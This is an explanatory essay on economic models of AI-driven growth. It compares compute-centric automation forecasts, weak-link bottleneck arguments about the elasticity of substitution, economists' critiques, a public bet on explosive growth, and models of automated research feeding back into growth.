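Computing capacity may not keep growing at this rate. In the model's starting year, chips improve by about 30 percent a year, so growing capacity 2.6-fold means roughly doubling spending on chips. From $200 billion in 2024, annual doubling would bring spending to almost $13 trillion in 2030, around a tenth of world output. Spending can't double many more times after that unless output has also started to grow much faster, so the feedback from output to investment matters most at this point. If AI has automated a lot of valuable work by about 2030, the added output can help pay for the next round of chips. Otherwise, the growth of compute has to slow, and every later date on the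 curve is pushed back.

### Where the model is weakest

The automation curve is the most important part of the model and has the least evidence behind it. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin complain that its shape is essentially made up. When they changed the FLOP gap from 55 to 40 percent of the distance between today's training runs and full automation, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Even when Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings available, growth reached 10 percent in 2030.

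Potlogea and Ho take this kind of result as a sign that their finding is robust. Benzell and Fradkin conclude instead that a useful model should at least allow for the possibility that no takeoff happens. They have the better argument, because trying many settings of a model tells us little about an assumption that all the settings share, and every default version of the curve ends at 100 percent. The FLOP gap is a fraction of the remaining distance, so a higher requirement for full automation also widens the range in which partial automation takes place. Even if full automation took 10^41 operations, the largest figure allowed, AI would still start automating new tasks in about six years on the compute trend above.

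Treating capability as a single scale is also a problem because a single measure of effective compute doesn't distinguish advances that add new abilities from those that only let existing abilities run on less compute, as when developers train a small model to copy a large one. Erdil and colleagues also cite work suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. In the default setup, full automation takes a training run of about 10^34 effective operations, even with the greatest possible help from compute used to run the model. If software efficiency reached its ceiling, that run would still take 10^30 real operations, well within that range.

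The model also leaves out data. Developers may run short of public text to train on, and data about physical work is expensive to collect because a person or machine has to do the work first. Fradkin adds that having enough compute for full automation doesn't guarantee that anyone will have found the right algorithm.

The model has a fixed list of tasks, as Korinek and Suh's does, and doesn't separate manual from mental work. In a generally admiring review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub asks for more discussion of how leaving out new tasks affects the results. His example is taking part in medical trials for drugs that AI has invented, work that exists only because of AI.

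Golub's larger worry is that the relationship between people and AI never changes in the model. An AI system that does routine work can make an experienced professional more valuable, and a later version might supervise or replace that professional. A constant σ can't represent this change. Benzell objects that it also treats every pair of tasks as equally substitutable, so that trimming a hedge is as good a substitute for driving a bus as for any other task. He recommends a low σ, because the few tasks that are hard to do without will hold the economy back even if most are easy to replace.

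Economists also question the use of a planner. Benzell points out that income would shift from workers to the owners of capital on an unprecedented scale, and that the two groups may save very different fractions of their income. He would rather let users set the saving rate. Competing companies also duplicate one another's training runs, which a planner would never do. But if five companies each trained their own model with a fifth of the compute, they would be only about a year behind the planner at current growth rates.

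Other omissions make the model too cautious. It holds TFP constant, so AI never invents anything outside its own chips and software. Fradkin mentions a factory that uses AI to decide when to run its heating and cooling, a simple gain that the model leaves out. Erdil and colleagues excluded TFP growth partly because, with many plausible values, it would have made growth accelerate to infinity, which their method can't handle. Korinek and Suh also studied this feedback from automated research.

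### What the model's builders expect

Cunningham lists the model at 30 percentage points of extra growth a year, more than 400 times Acemoglu's figure. But Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, while the model's follows from a set of assumptions. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI says the results are not its own forecasts and the quantities are much less reliable than the general patterns.

Cunningham reports that Ege Erdil, who started the project, also does not "personally predict" average growth of 30 percent in the United States over the ten years to about 2035. Erdil said that he expects such growth later and that the model itself may be wrong. In an essay for Epoch AI, he gives a median estimate of 20 years until AI can do all remote work, which excludes the physical jobs the model also automates.

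Most economists would still consider that a radical forecast. Erdil and his coauthor Tamay Besiroglu have since founded Mechanize, which the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel describes as aiming to automate all work, so they now have a financial interest in the outcome. Speakers on a later Epoch AI podcast expected growth to reach about 10 percent a year by 2035. One of them predicted that economists would call this figure insanely high and people in AI would call it insanely low.

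Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and studying the model didn't change their minds. Both think very powerful AI systems may come soon, but they object that world output can grow by 23 percent only if the average industry does, and that average includes work such as mining ore by hand and cleaning houses. Benzell doubts that investment could reach all those industries within two years, even if AGI arrived tomorrow.

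## Why output may lag behind what AI can do

Benzell's doubt about investment is part of a broader argument that AI could become extremely capable while the economy grows only a little faster than before. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress.

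### How much free tasks are worth

Suppose people do every task in an economy, all tasks matter equally, and AI then makes a share s of them free. The people who used to do those tasks move to the ones that remain. Output rises by the factor

(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, making half the tasks free quadruples output, the same ceiling as in the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones. If nobody changed jobs, output would only double.

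| Share of tasks AI makes free | Output at σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.07 times | 1.08 times | 1.11 times | 1.14 times |
| 30% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 2.4 times | 2.7 times | 4.0 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 18 times | 27 times | 100 times | 370 times |

Acemoglu expected AI to affect about 5 percent of tasks within ten years. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, output would rise by only 11 percent even if AI did those tasks for free, and it would not rise further until AI took over other tasks.

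Each number in the table is a ceiling on output, but growth toward it can still be very fast. The last column uses the σ of about 0.61 from Epoch AI's GATE model. In that column, output is 2.5 times as large when 30 percent of tasks are free, equal to five years of growth at 20 percent. This helps explain why Potlogea and Ho saw growth pass 20 percent in that model with only about 30 percent of tasks automated. Growth would be slower if the same increase took longer than five years.

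| Time AI takes to free 30% of tasks | Extra growth a year at σ = 0.3 | Extra growth a year at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 11% | 20% |
| 10 years | 5% | 10% |
| 15 years | 3.5% | 6% |
| 30 years | 1.7% | 3% |

Bottlenecks this strong therefore rule out permanent double-digit growth, but not temporary double-digit growth. Over the ranges in the table, the speed of automation also matters more than σ.

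*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reports a similar result from a version of Davidson's compute-centric model that caps the share of tasks AI could ever do. With a cap of 60 percent, annual growth in world output still peaked at 23 percent and was at least 10 percent from 2038 to 2048. The peak was 12 percent with a cap of 40 percent, and only 6 percent with a cap of 20 percent.

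### What drove growth after 1950

These calculations take the pace of automation as given. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure that pace for the United States since 1950. They used official data on output, labor and capital for the whole private business sector, and separate data for agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software.

No agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks essential to each sector, such as assembling an engine, and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". By their estimate, machines did 33 percent of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

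In Jones and Tonetti's model, switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to productivity at first. A restaurant buys a dishwashing machine when it becomes as cheap as a person washing dishes, so the switch initially saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a machine that starts out equal to a person is twice as productive after about 20 years. Acemoglu's calculation instead uses a fixed saving for each task.

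Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. At least 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. With σ at 0.3, the tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that almost no income came from them. The capital share would have fallen to nearly zero, compared with an actual 42 percent in 2023, and further improvements in the same machines would have been worth very little.

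This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on how much faster they improved than people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer show that machines improved much faster. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to find out how much the estimates vary, but this won't correct any tendency to call too many tasks automated.

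This model also leaves out new tasks, because when every task is essential, adding one creates another possible weak link and can lower output. Jones and Tonetti instead treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a tractor that steers by GPS.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti ran their model into the future under two scenarios. In the first, machines improve as fast as they did across the private sector. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. In both, machines gradually take over tasks in research as well.

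| | Private-sector pace | Computer-industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain on people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later on | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but not within 75 years | Growth explodes before 2060 |
| If people keep 3% of tasks forever | Growth eventually falls toward 0.5% | Growth eventually falls toward 0.5% |

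At the private-sector pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. For about 75 years, growth statistics would barely show whether machines will eventually be able to do every task.

The slow version has a surprising long run. If the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never quite gets there, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year. It follows from

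g = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, set at 1 percent, and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Their data imply a Φ of 0.95. With Φ at 0.90 the long-run rate would be 9 percent, and with Φ above 1 growth would never settle down at all. Nobody can measure Φ that precisely, so the 19 percent means little. The finding that the change would take generations at the historical pace is sturdier.

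The fast version is more relevant to AI, but its dates may be too early. It starts with growth at 4.2 percent, about twice the long-run American rate, because it assumes that machines everywhere already improve as fast as computers. If cranes and hospital equipment need another decade to reach that pace, the dates would be correspondingly later.

The figures have also changed from one version of the paper to the next. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites an earlier version, which predicted that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a version in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 if Moore's law comes to apply everywhere. That version sets σ at 0.2, which makes bottlenecks stronger than before, yet its growth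 exceeds the nearly 10 percent in the March version. Assumptions about how quickly machines improve evidently affect the forecast more than a modest change in σ does.

### Jones's case for a slow acceleration

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) presents the argument to a wider audience in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them changed the long-run rate. One explanation is that new ideas get harder to find, so growth would have slowed without these inventions. AI could be the next invention that keeps growth at 2 percent. It would still be very valuable in that case, because growth would be slower without it.

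Jones thinks the likely future lies between this and a dramatic acceleration, and that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. His main example of a weak link comes from his own profession. An economist's desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but economists aren't 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

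The example fits computers well but AI less well, because choosing a hypothesis is also mental work. In Huxiu's Chinese translation of the article, Jones lists proposing scientific experiments and proving theorems among the things AI agents can do. If AI learns to choose good questions, this bottleneck disappears. The remaining bottlenecks would mostly involve physical work, human contact, or someone's permission.

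*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the journal's managing editor, describes one of Jones's illustrative calculations. In it, AI replaces all mental labor, which supplies half of the economy's inputs, yet output rises by only 19 percent. The result depends on mental labor's share of inputs and on σ, the elasticity of substitution. With half the inputs free, the weak-link formula gives 19 percent when σ is 0.2, but output would double if σ were 0.5.

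The other assumption is that the replaced workers never do anything else. If they all moved to the remaining work in the labor-only economy above, output would rise by 138 percent, even with σ at 0.2. An accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician, so the gain over a few years would probably fall between 19 and 138 percent. But 19 percent is close to the least that free mental labor could add at that σ, and a poor guide to what it would add over 20 years.

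In the article's other well-known calculation, software is about 2 percent of the American economy, and making it free would raise output by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5. This is the value of having unlimited amounts of the software people buy today. It leaves out the work that better software could take over from lawyers, engineers or call centers, which most forecasts of fast growth focus on.

According to a disclosure in Huxiu's translation, Anthropic contacted Jones about a job after the article had reached the proof stage, and he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of the company since June 30, 2026.

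### How low is σ?

Most estimates of σ come from studies of how easily capital replaces labor. Jones and Tonetti cite an average estimate of 0.3 from a review by Gechert and colleagues, estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval, and estimates of about 0.4 to 0.5 from Young. All are below 1, which supports the existence of weak links, but the predicted gain in output varies widely across this range. In the labor-only formula, freeing 90 percent of tasks multiplies output by 27 at σ = 0.3 and by more than 2,000 at σ = 0.7.

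Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper bounds. When wages rise, a firm can use more of the tasks that machines already do or give machines additional tasks. Studies of capital and labor capture both responses, while σ covers only the first. GATE takes its value of 0.61 from the same kind of study, so by this reasoning that value is probably too high.

Their historical exercise supports this. With σ at 0.5, ChatGPT's estimates would imply that people's skill at their tasks and all other sources of productivity, taken together, declined by at least 0.9 percent a year for seven decades. That is hard to believe, so either σ is lower than 0.5 or machines took over fewer tasks than ChatGPT estimated.

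Spending on computers provides a second kind of evidence. If computers substituted easily for everything else, their share of income should have grown as they became cheaper. The share rose in the late 1990s, from 3.7 to 4.3 percent of private-sector income, but has since fallen to about 3 percent. It fell even though computers were spreading to more tasks, which should have pushed it up. The simplest explanation is that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1.

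AI is still in its rising phase. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) cites an estimate by Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that quality-adjusted AI production in the United States grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. In dollars, the AI sector produced only about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of the economy. The output of a sector this small in the national accounts can grow more than twentyfold in a year while the economy grows at an ordinary rate. Economists will learn more about σ from how the sector's share changes over the next decade than from any evidence they have now.

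Even good estimates for broad categories may not apply to single tasks. Suppose bus drivers' wages rise, cooks' wages don't, and people take fewer bus trips and eat out a little more. An economist could use that change to estimate how well one occupation's work substitutes for the other's, but the estimate wouldn't measure substitution between the tasks inside a bus driver's job. A bus company can't make up for less steering with more announcements, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks inside an occupation may be close to zero at first.

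Over time, however, firms can redesign the work so they no longer need the awkward task. A hotel whose guests open their doors with a phone doesn't need a machine that can hand over keys. Studies of broad categories miss this too, so they make bottlenecks look stronger than they are. The estimates also come from fairly small price changes. Nobody has observed what happens to the rest of the economy when half of all tasks become 99 percent cheaper, and using a constant σ in these models means assuming that the same pattern would hold.

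### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this isn't a forecast. They are responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has suggested that growth could reach 10 to 15 percent a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, who advises people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. Moll and Imas agree that AI's abilities are growing explosively, and point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

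They begin by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, because people's intuitions about growth rates are unreliable. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average about 6 percent over the next ten for the economy to double in 15 years.

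This check is useful but can't settle the question, because people's sense of what is plausible comes from the same 150 years of 2 percent growth that AI might interrupt. The weak-link formula gives the baseline better support. If AI frees 30 percent of tasks over 15 years and σ is 0.3, it adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. Added to the usual 2 percent, that would bring growth to about 5.5 percent, slightly above Moll and Imas's range.

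Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent annual growth is also far above Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise GDP by a total of 1 or 1.5 percent over a decade. People who argue against explosive growth therefore disagree with one another nearly as much as they disagree with Amodei.

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion. They argue that it happens only if five assumptions hold together:

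1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second assumption is the weak-link argument in terms of spending. Imas uses the history of lighting to show how this assumption can fail. A household in 1800 spent a day's pay lighting its rooms. By the 1990s, light was about 40,000 times cheaper after adjusting for inflation, but people didn't want that much more of it, so lighting became a tiny part of the economy. Automated services would shrink in the same way if people spent the money they saved on things AI can't supply. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which are services people value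 because another person provides them.

For the third assumption, Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners of capital. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income, so the island sells only 200 items a day although it could produce 10,000. In a numerical version, workers spend 90 percent of any extra income and owners spend 20 percent. When the labor share falls from 60 to 5 percent, output falls by almost half.

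Imas himself doubts this will happen. His simplest model has no investment, whereas real owners would put unspent money into new projects if interest rates fell far enough. Rich people have also kept finding new things to want, and governments could give everybody a share of the income from capital, as Alaska does with its oil fund. He concludes that weak demand could slow growth but probably not reverse it. Demand isn't a problem in the models with explosive growth because most of the output goes into building more machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, households invest 56 percent of output. It is unclear whether real owners would do the same when they already have all they want.

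Jones supports the fourth assumption, arguing that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner. If every link in a chain is essential, an attacker needs to break only one. AI must improve almost every task to make the whole economy more productive, but somebody could stop payments for a week by hacking only the financial system.

Moll and Imas go too far in saying that double-digit growth needs all five assumptions. In Korinek and Suh's main simulations, growth settles at 18 percent a year even though AI never speeds up research. GATE also produces explosive growth with TFP held constant. The fifth assumption would raise growth and might make up for failures elsewhere, but these models don't need it to reach 10 percent. The fourth need not hold completely, since an economy growing by 15 percent a year could absorb a good deal of damage. The first three are the serious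 obstacles, especially the speed of automation.

### The bet

In August 2026, Moll backed his view with a bet. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho bet Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill that by the end of 2033, US output per person would not have risen by at least 15 percent within any one-year period. Moll and Ho put up $240,000 against the others' $60,000, including $40,000 from Moll against $10,000 from MacAskill.

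The terms exclude a few ways of winning by accident. Output per person has to be 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

At odds of four to one, the bet is attractive to Moll if he thinks the chance of such growth is below 20 percent, and to MacAskill if he thinks it is higher. The bet is therefore weaker evidence of their beliefs than the size of the stakes suggests. Moll could also win and still be wrong about double-digit growth, because an economy growing by 12 percent a year from 2031 onward would never meet the 15 percent condition.

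### How fast firms have adopted AI

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes how slowly earlier technologies such as electricity and computers spread. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the United States until 1920. The microprocessor came out in 1971, and in 1990 people bought just 20 million personal computers. Both electric light and the home computer took about 30 years to reach half of households.

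Even after it was adopted, the steam engine produced modest gains compared with AI forecasts. It added about 0.2 percent a year to productivity growth for 20 years in the mid-nineteenth century, and about 0.38 percent a year for the next 20.

Businesses have been quick to try AI, but trying it is easier than reorganizing work around it. The Clark Center, which polls panels of economists, reports survey figures showing that most companies that use AI are still experimenting or running pilots, while about a third have begun to use it on a larger scale. In 2026, four Federal Reserve economists similarly found light use at most firms and only a small effect on total productivity growth.

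Official statistics may also misstate what AI has contributed so far. An article in the IMF's magazine (2026) argues that GDP data exaggerate AI's immediate effect and understate its broader one. A new data center counts as investment as soon as a company builds it. But the cost of training a model often counts as an ordinary business expense, so the statistics don't treat the finished model as an asset. They also miss some of the productivity gains at the firms that use it. Similar problems hid some of the early gains from computers.

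Better accounting would probably raise the figures somewhat, but it can't turn 2 percent growth into 10 percent. If AI already did a large part of the country's work, firms would be producing far more with the same staff, and they would notice this without official statistics. In the data through 2026, output has not visibly surged, even though very capable models have existed for some time. It is unclear how long that can last, because adoption of electricity and computers also looked unimpressive shortly before it accelerated.

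### Will AI speed up its own adoption?

AI may be able to do some of the work of reorganizing a firm to use it, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. This is the best reason to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies. An AI agent can use the same documents, email and programs as an office worker, and it can write the code that connects it to a company's old database. A firm might therefore reorganize in months instead of years.

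Moll and Imas reply that AI differs from a million new workers joining the economy. In a hospital, for example, a newly hired nurse can go wherever the work is, notice that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests, and take legal responsibility for a decision. An AI system that is excellent at writing up charts saves the other nurses some time, but the hospital has to rearrange their duties before it can treat more patients. AI can propose the new arrangement, but managers, insurers and regulators still have to accept it, and faster software doesn't speed up their decisions.

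Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, bottlenecks and slow automation, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. But an objection can make explosive growth unlikely without making it impossible. Several moderate obstacles can also combine to slow growth substantially. If adoption takes 15 years instead of five, and σ is 0.3 instead of 0.61, the extra growth from freeing 30 percent of tasks falls from 20 percent a year to 3.5 percent.

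A stronger force against delay is that bottlenecks make their own removal profitable. In the labor-only economy at σ = 0.5, each worker earns four times as much once half the tasks are free and a hundred times as much once 90 percent are, so a machine that can replace a worker is worth correspondingly more. If electricians earned 20 times today's wage, investors would put a great deal of money into robots that can wire a house.

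Investors are already putting large sums into AI, in what the Clark Center calls a "multi-trillion dollar bet". They expect large profits, but those profits might come from taking business from other companies instead of raising total output. Most of the money goes to chips and data centers, which do little to remove bottlenecks in physical work.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts already include part of this effect, because firms in their model automate more as wages rise. Growth still accelerates slowly at the private-sector pace, because high wages can't lead firms to automate a job until a machine exists that can do it. To forecast a much faster acceleration, one has to assume that such machines will arrive much sooner than history suggests.

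In a blog post, Bayesian Investor predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues that none of the remaining weak links will be human labor by then, so σ will stop mattering. Jones and Tonetti's model gives similar results once machines can do every task. The dispute is therefore mostly about when robots will be able to care for a confused patient at night or rewire an old building, two jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades.

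The evidence for 2030 is thin. The post extends METR's trend from software to physical tasks, although the length of tasks that AI can handle differs enormously between fields. It also cites research in which robots learned delicate movements, and argues that better software can make up for clumsy hardware. Even if that is right, manufacturers would have to build hundreds of millions of robots to replace most physical work.

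σ would still matter after the last human task disappeared. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the limits after 2030. If so, σ would determine how much an energy shortage held back everything else, as it now does for a shortage of workers.

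## Whether automating research makes growth accelerate

In Korinek and Suh's main simulations, full automation raises growth to 18 percent a year, where it stays. Building more of the same machines can make an economy grow fast, but growth speeds up further only if the machines keep getting better, because a single better design can improve every machine in the world. The most extreme forecasts, in which growth rises year after year, therefore depend on AI that produces ideas as well as goods.

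### How research turns into growth

Economists describe research with an idea production function. In the version that Korinek and colleagues use in their September 2026 scenario model, it is

growth rate of A = ν × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

where A is the stock of ideas, R is research input, and ν is a constant that sets the scale. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. φ, which Korinek and Suh call θ, measures how past discoveries affect the next one. If φ is below 1, each further percent of improvement takes more research than the last, so growth is semi-endogenous.

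*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results in many industries, products and firms, and found that research productivity was falling sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Conversable Economist (2020) quotes the paper's estimate that research productivity in chips fell by 7 percent a year. Since density doubled about every two years, each doubling took roughly 15 percent more research than the one before.

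Ideas for the economy as a whole are much harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimate that 1−φ is about 3.1 when λ is 1. At that value, each time TFP doubles, the economy needs nearly nine times as much research to keep growing at the same rate.

When research input rises by 1 percent, technology eventually rises by λ/(1−φ) percent. This long-run multiplier is about 0.32 for the whole economy and about 5 for chips. Korinek and colleagues measure ideas and research in slightly different units and get 0.35 for the economy. In their model without AI, research spending has to grow by about 4.8 percent a year to keep ideas growing at 1.67 percent.

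### A one-time gain, faster growth or an explosion

If AI permanently doubled research input and changed nothing else, the stock of ideas would at first grow by 3.3 percent a year instead of 1.67, based on the numbers of Korinek and colleagues. The easier discoveries would then run out sooner, and growth would gradually return to its old rate. The stock of ideas would end up 27 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, with a little over half of that gain coming in the first 15 years.

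Aghion and colleagues find the same kind of one-time gain when machines take over a fixed share of research tasks and σ is below 1. The number of machines keeps growing, but scarce human researchers still limit the pace of discovery.

Growth rises permanently if machines keep taking over more of the research. As in production, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year at σ = 0.5 has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by about 2 percent a year. With a multiplier of 0.35, this raises the annual growth rate of ideas by 0.7 percentage points.

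If σ were exactly 1, a single step of automation would permanently raise growth. If it were above 1, growth would explode without any further automation, because capital alone could produce ideas. Aghion and colleagues take this as one reason to think σ is below 1 in research.

Once machines do all the research, each discovery can speed up the next. If the first doubling of a technology takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a fixed date. Type I is their term for the milder acceleration in their model of fully automated production, where output stays finite at every date.

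### How much automation an explosion takes

If σ is 1 in both production and research, an explosion doesn't require full automation. The condition for one is β_R / [(1−β) × (1−φ)] > 1, where β_R and β are the shares of research and production tasks that machines do. Aghion and colleagues derived this condition before Korinek and Suh used it. The table applies it with 1−φ at 3.1 and output proportional to A.

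| Share of research tasks that machines do | Share of production tasks they must also do |
|---|---|
| 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 75% | 76% |
| 100% | 68% |

Even fully automated research is therefore not enough to make the whole economy explode. When σ is 1, β equals the capital share, which is now about 40 percent in the United States, well short of the 68 percent required. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their survey that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it.

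The original proof of the condition had an error in its last step. Jones notes on a copy of the chapter that Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, and that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro later produced an elegant one. The condition therefore still holds, but when σ is below 1, which Aghion and colleagues consider the natural case, machines have to do every task before growth explodes.

Aghion and colleagues also list obstacles that could remain after full automation. Human researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, and AI might not have this problem. But the paper also compares research to fishing, where AI may help the fishermen although "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". If the best discoveries have already been made, AI would have only lesser ones left to find.

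Physical laws are another obstacle. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly and face a hard limit on how much heat they can turn into work. Inventors could also lose their incentive to fund research. If each invention is replaced almost immediately by a newer one, its inventor earns nothing from it and stops paying for the parts of research that still need people.

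### The case for even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) are more favorable to the idea of explosive growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, the best-known review of the arguments. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They use the usual 30 percent threshold but measure growth from the previous peak in world output, so recoveries from disasters don't count.

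Their main argument is that an economy of machines has increasing returns. If AI can replace workers, people can use output to increase every input, including research. With Bloom and colleagues' multiplier of 0.32, growth accelerates even if scarce land or other limits mean that doubling all the machines raises output by only 60 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu say the same theory explains much of history. For thousands of years, better technology fed more people, who produced more ideas, and growth sped up. In the twentieth century, richer families had fewer children, and growth stopped speeding up. AI would restore the old feedback by letting machines add to the workforce as children once did. They acknowledge that other theories give more weight to institutions, and that if those theories are right, a larger workforce might not have the same effect.

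A separate argument needs no research at all. If AI workers are cheap enough, an economy can grow explosively just by building more of them. In their calculation, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. Using chip prices at the time and an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, they put the cost at $15,000. A saving rate of 20 percent would then be enough, and many countries save that much. The brain estimate matters enormously, however. At 10^16, the bottom of the range that Restrepo cites, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produced. Cheaper chips would make the condition easier to meet.

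They also count the temporary surge in output from automating many tasks in a few years, which the weak-link formula produces as well.

Of the nine objections they examine, Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously, but they think that stopping an explosion would usually require lasting coordination among all countries. They fairly complain that many other objections don't say how much they would slow growth, though an obstacle can be real even if nobody has measured it. Their even odds are a judgment and are higher than Davidson's 2021 estimate, which gave explosive growth this century a 30 percent chance even if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

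### Feedback among software, chips and the economy

In their condition, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat all research as one activity with one multiplier. But the multiplier for chips is about 15 times the multiplier for the whole economy, and AI companies are automating their own research first. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) therefore use a model with several research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

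Automation strengthens both technological and economic feedback in the model. In the technological loop, better software makes AI researchers more capable, they design better chips, and those chips run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

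Davidson and colleagues set up a simple simulation to match trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the equations reach a singularity within six years. Nothing physical can become infinite, so some limit outside the model would have to take over by then. The simulation assumes that AI has fully automated software research and doesn't predict when that will happen.

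A simplified example shows why 5 percent can matter. Suppose σ is 1. The amount of research AI does depends on how efficient its software is, how much compute a dollar buys, and how much money people spend on it. Each of these improves through its own loop. The strength of a research loop is the share of its research that AI does, times the multiplier. Growth explodes if the loops' strengths add up to more than 1.

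| Loop | Share AI does | Multiplier | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 100% | 0.44 to 1 | 0.44 to 1 |
| Chip research | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Other research and production | 5% | – | 0.11 |

The last row assumes that ordinary capital earns 40 percent of income. The software loop alone would need a multiplier above 1 to make growth accelerate, but 0.64 is enough if the other two loops contribute a little.

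The size of the software multiplier is uncertain. The default settings of GATE, Epoch AI's model, imply about 0.44, which gives a total of 0.80 and no explosion. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, which roughly corresponds to a central estimate of 1 for the multiplier. It gives the chip technology loop a 65 percent chance and the chip production loop an 80 percent chance. Halperin and Houlden, two of Davidson's coauthors, did the mathematical work behind Forethought's estimates, so these estimates are not independent support for the 2026 model.

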